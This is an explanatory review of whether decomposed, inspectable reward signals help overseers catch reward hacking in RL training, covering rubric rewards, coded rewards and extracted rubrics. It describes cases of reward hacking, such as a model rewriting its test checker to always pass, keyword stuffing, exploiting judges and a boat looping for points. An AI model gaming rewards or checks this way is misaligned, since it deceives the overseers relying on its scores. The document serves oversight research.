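# Do inspectable, decomposed reward signals help overseers catch reward hacking?

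## Decomposed rewards and what it takes to catch reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system being trained, called the *policy*, produces an output such as a chat answer or a series of actions on a computer. A scoring procedure assigns the output a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the policy is a language model, it takes in a prompt and produces a response. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest of the group.

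The reward stands in for something that nobody can measure directly at scale. A developer may want medical answers that help patients, but no formula can check a million responses for that, so the developer writes or trains a substitute, known as a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between $r^*(x,y)$, the quality that developers want from response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$, the reward that training uses. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Stronger optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where the proxy is a poor guide to quality, and the score can then keep rising while quality does not. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

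*Reward hacking* occurs when the measured reward goes up while the intended quality stays flat or falls. It can be mild or blatant. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fills a recommendation letter with gratuitous superlatives when the score depends partly on how many positive words the letter contains. It also describes a model with access to its own test file that replaces the checking function with one that always passes.

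*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this rarely holds. Across all stochastic policies, one of the two reward functions must be constant, unless both rank every policy identically. Developers therefore can't count on designing an unhackable reward, so someone has to monitor training.

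*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, which for a language model would usually be the model before this round of training. Suppose that quality rises from 50 to 60 during a run and then falls to 55, while the training reward rises throughout. This isn't hacking under that definition, because 55 is still above 50. An *overseer*, the person or automated system responsible for noticing that training has gone wrong, would still want to know about the fall. The looser definition covers it, and also gives hacking an *onset*, the training step at which the training reward and quality start to diverge.

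### Rewards with readable parts

Training needs a single number for each response, the scalar reward. That number often comes from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human preferences to score responses. The overseer then sees a score, such as 0.77, but not the reasons for it. With a *decomposed reward*, the training system computes the number from several *components*, and the overseer can inspect each one.

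The most common decomposed rewards in recent language-model work are rubrics. A *rubric* is a weighted list of written criteria for judging a response, and a checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no items. A language model called a *judge* (some papers say "verifier") decides whether the response meets each criterion. The second kind of decomposed reward comes from a trained reward model with several outputs, called heads, each of which scores one named attribute such as helpfulness or verbosity. The third kind, the *symbolic reward*, comes from explicit code, rules or logic, with no learned scorer. For example, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes code that checks whether a response obeys length and style instructions.

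A reward can be readable without being decomposed. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the familiar reward for maths or programming, one point if the answer matches or the tests pass, is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion. Anyone can read it, but it has no second criterion to compare with the first.

Language-model researchers borrowed the rubric from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models. For HealthBench, a large example, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Training on written criteria goes back at least to Constitutional AI in 2022, which applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. By 2025 researchers were writing a separate rubric for each prompt,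 or having language models write it, and using the scores directly as reward. Chen and colleagues date the period of rubrics as reward signals to 2025 and 2026.

Large developers use rubric-like criteria in training, but they document them unevenly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds such criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the most explicit of these. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers replaced conventional scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a judge. The judge is the policy itself, trained to grade as well as to answer, so any marks an overseer reads come from the system being overseen. Outside the large developers' own pipelines, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training runs on five datasets,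 and in four of them a model judge grades against a rubric or an expert's answer.

Decomposed rewards are appealing partly because they promise to be legible. Shan and Shao define rubrics as breaking evaluation into "interpretable, auditable components", and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics attract developers because they offer more interpretable and controllable supervision than a single overall rating. Calling the components auditable means that someone could inspect them. Whether inspecting them helps an auditor catch more reward hacking is a separate, empirical question.

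### How a rubric becomes a number

Mahmoud and colleagues give the formula in a form that covers most cases. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the response and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

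A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute value of the weight of each fault it avoids. Its score is the total it earns divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a patient on blood thinners asks about a missed dose, and the rubric for grading the answer has weights of +5, +3, +2 and −3.

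| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct instruction for the missed dose | +5 | met: 5 | met: 5 |
| Says when to call a doctor | +3 | missed: 0 | met: 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met: 2 | met: 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding | −3 | avoided: 3 | committed: 0 |
| Reward | | 10/13 | 10/13 |

Both responses score about 0.77. Response A left out some useful advice, while Response B gave advice that could put the patient in hospital. An overseer who sees only the totals has no way to tell them apart, and neither does GRPO, which would reinforce both equally if they turned up in the same group. The row of marks separates them at a glance. (The formula has another quirk. A blank page commits no faults and so earns 3/13.)

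The literature describes at least three methods as rubric rewards, but of these only explicit aggregation gives an overseer a separate score for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with implicit aggregation. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion and a weighted sum combines the scores, much as above. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version gave the strongest results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over a judge that rated responses without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as more interpretable but sometimes brittle. In the third method, Kimi K2's judge ranks responses in pairs against several sets of rubrics and has some freedom to weigh those rubrics against its own priors.

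### What an overseer can do with the parts

Overseers can look for weaknesses in the reward before training starts, when there is no hacking to observe yet, by reading the specification. For example, a careful reader can predict that a criterion such as "mentions side effects" could lead a policy to mention side effects in every answer, relevant or not. Some developers build this check into the writing of rubrics. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs a language model to write criteria that a policy can't easily satisfy with stock templates, keyword stuffing or length. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, on the grounds that existing fixes act during training and leave the faulty rubric unchanged.

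During training, the overseer can plot each component over time. With the blood-thinner rubric, suppose the typical response at step 100 gives the correct instruction and avoids ibuprofen but does nothing else right, scoring 8/13, or 0.62. By step 300, the typical response looks like Response B. The scalar curve rises from 0.62 to 0.77, just as it would if the policy were getting better, but the ibuprofen curve shows that fault going from no responses to nearly all of them.

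In practice the plot is harder to draw, because prompt-specific rubrics don't share criteria. Gunjal and colleagues generated between 7 and 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 responses to every prompt. Scoring each item separately would produce between 2.2 and 6.4 million scores in one pass through the data, and hardly any criterion would recur from one prompt to the next. Someone has to group the criteria into categories before plotting a curve, and the choice of categories determines which changes will be visible. Reward models with fixed heads and symbolic rewards with fixed terms avoid this problem because the same components apply to every response. Shan and Shao list abnormal patterns of correlation between criteria as a potential diagnostic.

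Decomposed rewards can also help a reviewer examine a single suspicious response. Mahmoud and colleagues prompted the judge to give a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion, so a reviewer who wonders why an answer scored 0.77 can find the criterion that failed and check the judge's reasoning against the text. This is a different task from watching curves, and a reviewer who is excellent at it may still never open the right response if nothing in the overall record looks suspicious.

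All of these uses except the first depend on the marks being right. If the judge fails to notice the ibuprofen, Response B gets all 13 points, and the overseer sees no problem in either the total or the breakdown. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies do learn to exploit judges in this way. The marks also don't reflect faults that no criterion mentions.

### Detection and prevention

Much of the published evidence on rubrics and reward hacking concerns whether hacking happens rather than whether anyone notices it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric-based rewards "substantially mitigate reward over-optimization". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a method that drops a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric the policy optimises keeps changing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the reward aggregates the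 criteria while holding the training prompts fixed, then tests the trained models on outside benchmarks and on physicians' criteria kept out of training. In all three, the outcome of interest is the quality of the trained policy.

Results like these matter to a developer, but they don't directly show whether an overseer can catch reward hacking. If a new rubric halves the amount of hacking, an overseer reading the logs might catch all of what remains, or none of it. Conversely, a policy can quickly exploit a crude reward made of four visible terms, yet an engineer may diagnose the problem even faster. Wang and colleagues' survey treats detection and mitigation in separate chapters, and the distinction is worth keeping even when one mechanism does both. For instance, Kimi K2's developers added a "hack-check layer" that looks for responses falsely claiming to have followed an instruction. This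 detector is part of the verification that produces the reward, so training also puts pressure on the policy to get past it.

When a study does measure hacking as it happens, a subtler confusion is to credit the decomposed reward with detection that comes mostly from a second judge. The usual method has a *training judge* produce the reward and a *reference judge*, which is a stronger model or a panel of them, score the same responses only as a check. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps and tracks both the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the reference judge rejects. Computing that share requires judgments on individual criteria, but the gap between total scores already raises an alarm without them. To credit the breakdown, a study would have to show that it helps an overseer who already has the reference judge's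 totals. The reference judge can also be wrong, and *Rubric Dropout* states that its stronger model is not ground truth.

### A fair test of the breakdown

An experiment that compares overseers' judgments with and without the reward components would settle the question. Experimenters would need a set of training runs, some hacked and some clean, and a source other than the reward that tells them which are which. An overseer would review the record of each run with only the total reward, and the same overseer, or an equivalent one, would review the same record with the components added. Everything else would stay the same, including the sample responses, the time allowed and any second judge. Experimenters would then score both conditions on hits, false alarms, onset error and confidence.

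Hits are the share of hacked runs that the overseer flags. They mean little on their own, because an overseer who flags everything scores 100%. False alarm rates can also vary widely between overseers. Quan and colleagues gave six language models 5,021 responses, some hacked and some clean, and asked each model for the probability that a response was a hack. With the cut-off at 50%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean responses and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. If an overseer reviews 1,000 responses of which 50 are hacks, the first rate produces about 21 false alarms and the second about 335, enough that most people would stop reading the alerts. A fair test should also include clean runs where the reward climbs steeply for good reasons, since an anxious overseer will mistake those for hacks.

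Onset error is the number of steps between when hacking began and when the overseer says it began. If the overseer dates the onset too late, the developer wastes computing time and may be left with a damaged model, while dating it too early means discarding real improvement. If the experimenters run their reference judge every 20 steps, they can't date the true onset more precisely than that.

Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy because a breakdown of the reward could change how sure overseers feel without changing how often they are right. An overseer who reports 90% confidence should be correct about nine times in ten. If seeing the components raises reported confidence from 70% to 90% while accuracy stays at 70%, the breakdown has done harm that a count of hits and false alarms would not show.

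Earlier studies have varied only what an overseer sees. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) showed language models either one coding transcript at a time or a group of them. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of hacks when it saw transcripts singly, and detection consistently improved with larger groups. Quan and colleagues instead removed the "thinking" text from the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of hacked from clean responses, this raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered that of the stronger Qwen Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. Reward components could easily do the same as the thinking text, which hindered the weaker overseer and helped the stronger one. This is a reason to test several overseers of different ability and report their results separately.

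The main obstacle is cost, because a test about training runs needs many runs. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, could afford only one random seed for each configuration. With twenty hacked runs, catching one more changes the hit rate by five percentage points. Testing overseers on individual responses is much cheaper, and thousands of examples are available, but it measures how well they locate a fault in one answer, not how well they detect the onset of hacking.

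## Reward functions written in code or logic

A reward written in code or logic should be the easiest kind to oversee, because anyone can read every term before training starts and there is no judge to misgrade a response. Most of the evidence comes from robots, simulated cars and games, where programmers have long written rewards by hand.

The usual form is a weighted sum. A typical example is the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examine in detail. It can be written as

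$$r = d + \frac{v}{20} - \frac{c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(s + o).$$

Each letter stands for a change since the last time step: metres of progress along the route ($d$), speed in km/h ($v$), collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 ($c$), and how much of the car overlaps the pavement ($s$) and the opposite lane ($o$). Training maximises the sum over the whole drive, known as the return. Knox and colleagues estimated the return for three drives on a 1 km route, and a log of the components would look like this:

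| Component | Completes the route | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |

Wrecking the car lowers the reward by only as much as losing two hundredths of a millimetre of progress, so crashing still scores 501 points more than staying parked. The table also shows that the choice of which numbers to log matters. An overseer who plots the weighted components sees a flat collision line whether or not the cars crash. Plotting the raw damage, before weighting, would show a jump from 0 to 1.

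A sum of per-step terms is poorly suited to tasks that depend on the order of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events occur and outputs reward on those transitions. In the paper's example, an agent should bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent reaches the coffee. Reaching the office while the machine is in $u_1$ ends the episode with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with a reward of 0.

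The total reward for an episode is always 0 or 1, so every failure scores 0, but a log of the machine's states shows how the agent failed. If the agent never finds the coffee, the machine stays in $u_0$. If the agent breaks a decoration on the way to the coffee, the machine goes straight from $u_0$ to the end. If it breaks one while carrying the coffee, the machine passes through $u_1$ first.

However, the log is only as good as the code that detects the events, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the labelling function. In their grid, the coffee event occurs whenever the agent stands on the coffee square. If someone used the same rule on a physical robot, the robot could drive up to the coffee machine, take nothing and roll on to the office, and the log would record a perfect delivery. (Toro Icarte and colleagues exposed the structure of the reward to help agents learn faster. They didn't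 test whether it helps a person supervise them.)

### Auditing a reward on paper

Reading a reward function can uncover serious faults. Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which they examined in detail. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

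| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for behaviour that should lead to good outcomes, on top of reward for the outcomes | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward |
| Preference order | Return ranks two drives differently from how people would | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving still beats staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
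| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in the trained policy that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one racing car kept to the centre of the track at the expense of its racing line |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
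| Incomplete description | Missing details such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 papers |

The risk-tolerance check catches rewards that look reasonable. One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for getting a car across an intersection. It gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a successful crossing returns 0.8, waiting until time runs out returns −1 and crashing halfway returns −10.1. If the car crosses safely with probability $p$, driving and waiting are equally good when

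$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would therefore still score better than a car that never moved. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious of the nine would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

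This is good evidence that reading helps overseers find faulty rewards, but not that it helps them catch hacked training runs. Knox and colleagues didn't show that any trained car had learned to crash for points, and they suspect that designers had already removed the catastrophic loopholes by trial and error. The auditors also knew what to look for, since a crash is the obvious worry with a car. For nine of the ten papers, they had to write to the authors to find out exactly what the problem was, so these rewards were less readable in practice than in principle.

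It's also unclear how much the separate terms helped. The preference and risk checks only compare total returns, so someone with a simulator and a black-box reward could run them too. The formula made the checks easier because Knox and colleagues could use it to estimate the returns without simulating any drives. But finding shaped, missing or redundant terms does require seeing the terms.

### Experts who wrote flawed rewards

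People who understand reinforcement learning can write an incorrect reward function even when it is readable and the problem is tiny. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 such people, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward function for a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

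Booth and colleagues then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had failed to specify the task.

One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

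Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible as a grade for its situation. A rough calculation shows why, for the layout where the food is nine steps from the water. Drinking earns 0.3 per step. An agent that reaches the food earns 1 per step, but only for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, so it gains around 7 points compared with drinking. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step, and loses nearly 12 points compared with drinking.

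Most of the experts (83%) described grading the states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet gave that state 0.5 in their own reward function, which failed when food and water were far apart.

The participants were designing rewards under time pressure, and a fresh auditor might have caught more of the mistakes. A log counting how often the agent was in each state could also have helped. Under the drinking policy, the agent would be hungry at nearly every step, and an overseer who knew the goal would notice this much faster from the counts than from the four numbers.

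### Plain rules with hidden exploits

The best-known example of an agent exploiting a clear rule in a surprising way comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players.

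DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of how a shaping reward can change the optimal policy. The reward rule was fully visible and fits in one sentence, but the exploit depended on where the targets were, how quickly they came back and how tightly the boat could turn. A log of this reward would have shown only one component, targets hit, and its value would have risen. A plot of progress around the course would have revealed the exploit, but progress wasn't part of the reward.

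The code specifies the reward for each step, while an exploit is a course of behaviour that collects a lot of reward in a particular environment. Working out the exploit requires knowing what the environment allows and what the training algorithm can find, and the code contains neither. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that designers write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, so the reward is only evidence of what they want and can lead to bad behaviour in scenarios they didn't consider. These scenarios needn't look difficult. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a search for revealing test environments found a fairly empty road with two human-driven cars, where the autonomous car crashed.

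A reward with the same text can also produce different outcomes depending on how the developer trains the policy. Booth and colleagues tested one reward 1,000 times at each of two values of the discount factor, which controls how much future reward counts. The agents did well at 0.8, with a cumulative score between 86,653 and 101,922, but scored only between 4,965 and 20,234 at 0.99. For language models, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of using a proxy reward grows exponentially as the developer relaxes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

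Recent robot benchmarks have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the coded rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two of the researchers, acting as raters, judged all nine to be moving unnaturally. Because training sometimes produces strange gaits by accident, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much reward.

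### A length reward for language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained language models for up to 5,000 steps on rewards written as simple formulas. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's responses with a strong reward model, which served as their "gold" standard.

The simplest formula was the number of words divided by 100. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the training reward kept rising. An overseer could guess from the formula that the policy would pad its answers, but not when the padding would start to do harm. An earlier study found that rewarding length worked well, but it trained for at most 400 steps, which Kim and Seo think was too short to see the decline.

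Next they multiplied the length by the share of three-word sequences in the response that were distinct, in order to discourage repetition. A little algebra shows what the combined rule rewards. A response with $W$ words contains $W-2$ three-word sequences. If $U$ of them are distinct, the reward is

$$\frac{W}{100}\cdot\frac{U}{W-2} \approx \frac{U}{100}.$$

The policy earns points for producing as many new three-word sequences as it can, on any subject. Kim and Seo found that this reward often encouraged irrelevant content, and the gold score still fell eventually, though by much less. The drastic drop disappeared once they added a factor for how closely the response matched the question. Their final version also treated factual questions differently from open-ended ones, and the gold score kept rising on both datasets they used.

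In this case, readable parts made the reward easy to repair, because each factor had a clear purpose and Kim and Seo could see which one was missing. But they used the gold scores, not the parts, to detect the problem. The gold standard is also a reward model, so it may itself be biased toward long answers.

### Giving the components to a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing reward signals with and without separate components. It used GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, the system trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 revised the best one. Every function had to return its components separately. Before each revision, GPT-4 received a list of how each component had changed during training, along with the true task score.

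Ma and colleagues then removed the component values, leaving GPT-4 with only the task score. Average performance on nine robot tasks, measured relative to rewards written by human experts, fell by 28.6%. GPT-4 had the true task score in both conditions, so the components added something beyond that score. However, Ma and colleagues measured how well the robots did their tasks and did not ask GPT-4 whether a run had been hacked. Component values can also be useful for reasons unrelated to hacking. For example, if one component stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale it.

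Newer results make even the performance gain less certain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices from systems of this kind, across up to three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and feedback on individual components wasn't one of them. The benefit doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other tasks, though the benchmark doesn't refute the original result because its tasks differed from those Ma and colleagues used.

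The code that Ma and colleagues print as an example also shows how a component's name can mislead. The reward is for turning an object in a robot hand, and it subtracts 0.2 times a term called `angular_velocity_penalty`. For a spin speed $\omega$ above 0.5, the term equals

$$e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)},$$

and below 0.5 it is zero. This means that the penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. It is about 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. An overseer who saw this penalty drop towards zero would naturally conclude that the object had slowed down, when it might be spinning three times as fast as the threshold. The mistake is visible in the code, but only to someone who works through the formula instead of trusting the label.

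### Searching for what the reward favours

An overseer can have a computer search for behaviour that earns a lot of reward and inspect the results, rather than reading the rule and trying to imagine exploits. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used this approach to learn a reward model. Their system uses a model of the environment to generate hypothetical behaviour, including behaviour that maximises the predicted reward. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system retrains the reward model on the labels. If the reward model has a loophole, the user should see it before anyone deploys the agent.

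They tested this on a simple navigation task with a goal to reach and a trap to avoid. With the made-up behaviour, the reward model rarely mistook a neutral or unsafe position for a good one, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment produced agents that failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated and always gave correct labels. The method also showed them other kinds of behaviour, such as behaviour the reward model was uncertain about, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward-maximising examples alone.

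The same search works on coded rewards, and CoastRunners is in effect an accidental example. The search needs only the total reward, but the components can then help explain why the behaviour scores so well. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with an undesirable habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and comparing the two returns. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole, and breaking the difference down by term would show which term is responsible.

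A search that finds nothing may have been weaker than the training run that follows. The behaviour it generates can also be too unrealistic for a person to judge. Reddy and colleagues got the best results on a car-racing game when they kept the behaviour realistic, but in the navigation task they had to allow impossible moves to reach the trap.

The person watching also has to recognise the fault. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with someone's preferences between behaviours, and warns that the metric can mislead designers if the stated preferences are inaccurate. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for robot arms handling objects (0.78), but only weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26).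 One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's coded reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A rater could easily miss that in a video, but a plot of contact force would make it obvious.

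## Extracting readable criteria from an opaque reward model

A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses has no separate terms for an overseer to read. Any criteria it learned are encoded in its weights, which often number in the billions. Researchers have tried to extract these criteria after training, either by describing the reward model's choices in words or by splitting up its internal calculations. Unlike the terms of a coded reward, which produce the score directly, extracted criteria may not match how the reward model actually scores responses, so someone has to check them.

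### Fitting a rubric to a reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method from OpenAI. It searches for a written rubric that leads a judge to make the same choices as the reward model. The judge is a fixed reasoning model, so only the rubric changes. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, with whatever criteria and scoring scheme it likes.
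2. The judge compares pairs of responses using each rubric, and ARGO measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched best.
4. ARGO reviews the attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

ARGO compares probabilities, not just verdicts. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $p$ be the probability that $y_1$ is better according to the reward model, and $q$ the same probability according to the judge. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average divergence between the two:

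$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right].$$

The quantity in brackets, called the KL divergence, is zero when $p=q$ and grows as $p$ and $q$ move apart. If $p$ is 55% and $q$ is 45%, the judge and the reward model choose different winners, but the penalty is only 0.02. If $p$ is 90% and $q$ is 10%, the penalty is 1.76. Getting clear-cut pairs right therefore matters far more than near ties.

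### What ARGO exposed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A), the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). A top-scoring rubric for Population A puts relevance and concrete deliverables, such as code, lists and names, ahead of accuracy. It notes that deliverables are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also lists a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone that confirms the user's view, and it warns of a possible penalty for refusing to guess. The rubric for Population B instead penalises invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. (The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast isn't purely one of taste.)

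An overseer who read the Population A rubric before training could predict that a policy might learn to hand over confident, finished-looking work with mistakes in it, and to agree with users too readily. Sodhi and colleagues make much the same prediction and compare it with the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, but they didn't train a policy to test it.

Another reward model, for web pages, was trained on people's aesthetic comparisons of pages with the same content. The rubric extracted from it gives the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page works. In one example, the reward model scored a page higher for its stronger layout even though the page had broken buttons. This is understandable given its training, but a developer who used it as the only reward for building web pages could easily end up with attractive pages that don't work.

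### How much the rubric leaves out

Rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs for Population A, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices. Guessing would give 50%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths over noise in the users' choices, which leaves a cleaner pattern to describe.

Even with the better rubrics, the judge and the reward model choose different winners in about one pair in four. Some of these pairs will be near ties. Others may depend on something the reward model scores but the rubric omits, and an exploit could rely on that omission without the overseer seeing any sign of it in the rubric. The 76% agreement rate probably also overstates how much the rubric explains. A capable judge would agree with the reward model on many pairs even without a rubric, because both tend to favour relevant,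 correct answers.

A bigger problem is that the rubric is fitted to pairs of ordinary responses, while reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards unusual ones. Adding a criterion to the rubric improves the fit only if it separates some of the responses in the dataset. If the reward model gives extra points for something that ordinary responses never contain, a rubric can match the reward model's scores perfectly on the dataset and still omit the flaw.

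The best-fitting rubrics were also less explicit. Early rubrics for Population B had elaborate caps and overrides, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score of any answer with invented references. Later rubrics dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement rose. The overseer still gets a readable list of criteria but no longer sees how much each one counts.

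Sodhi and colleagues are unsure what an overseer can do after finding a bad criterion. For example, deleting the line about minor inaccuracies might not produce a more accurate policy, and might introduce a new fault. They propose testing this by editing a rubric, training a policy on the edited version and measuring how its behaviour changes.

### Splitting the score into internal features

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks down the reward model's activations (the numbers a layer outputs for a given text) instead of its choices. It is a small network that learns to rebuild those activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing that a person can name, such as profanity.

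This gives a breakdown of the reward because the last step in a typical reward model is a weighted sum. If $h$ is the list of activations just before that step, the score is $w\cdot h + b$. The autoencoder approximates $h$ as a constant plus $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $d_i$ is its direction. Substituting this into the score gives

$$R \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c, \qquad \omega_i = w\cdot d_i.$$

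The weight $\omega_i$ is the same for every response. The result is an additive scorecard that lists the active features and the points each one adds or subtracts.

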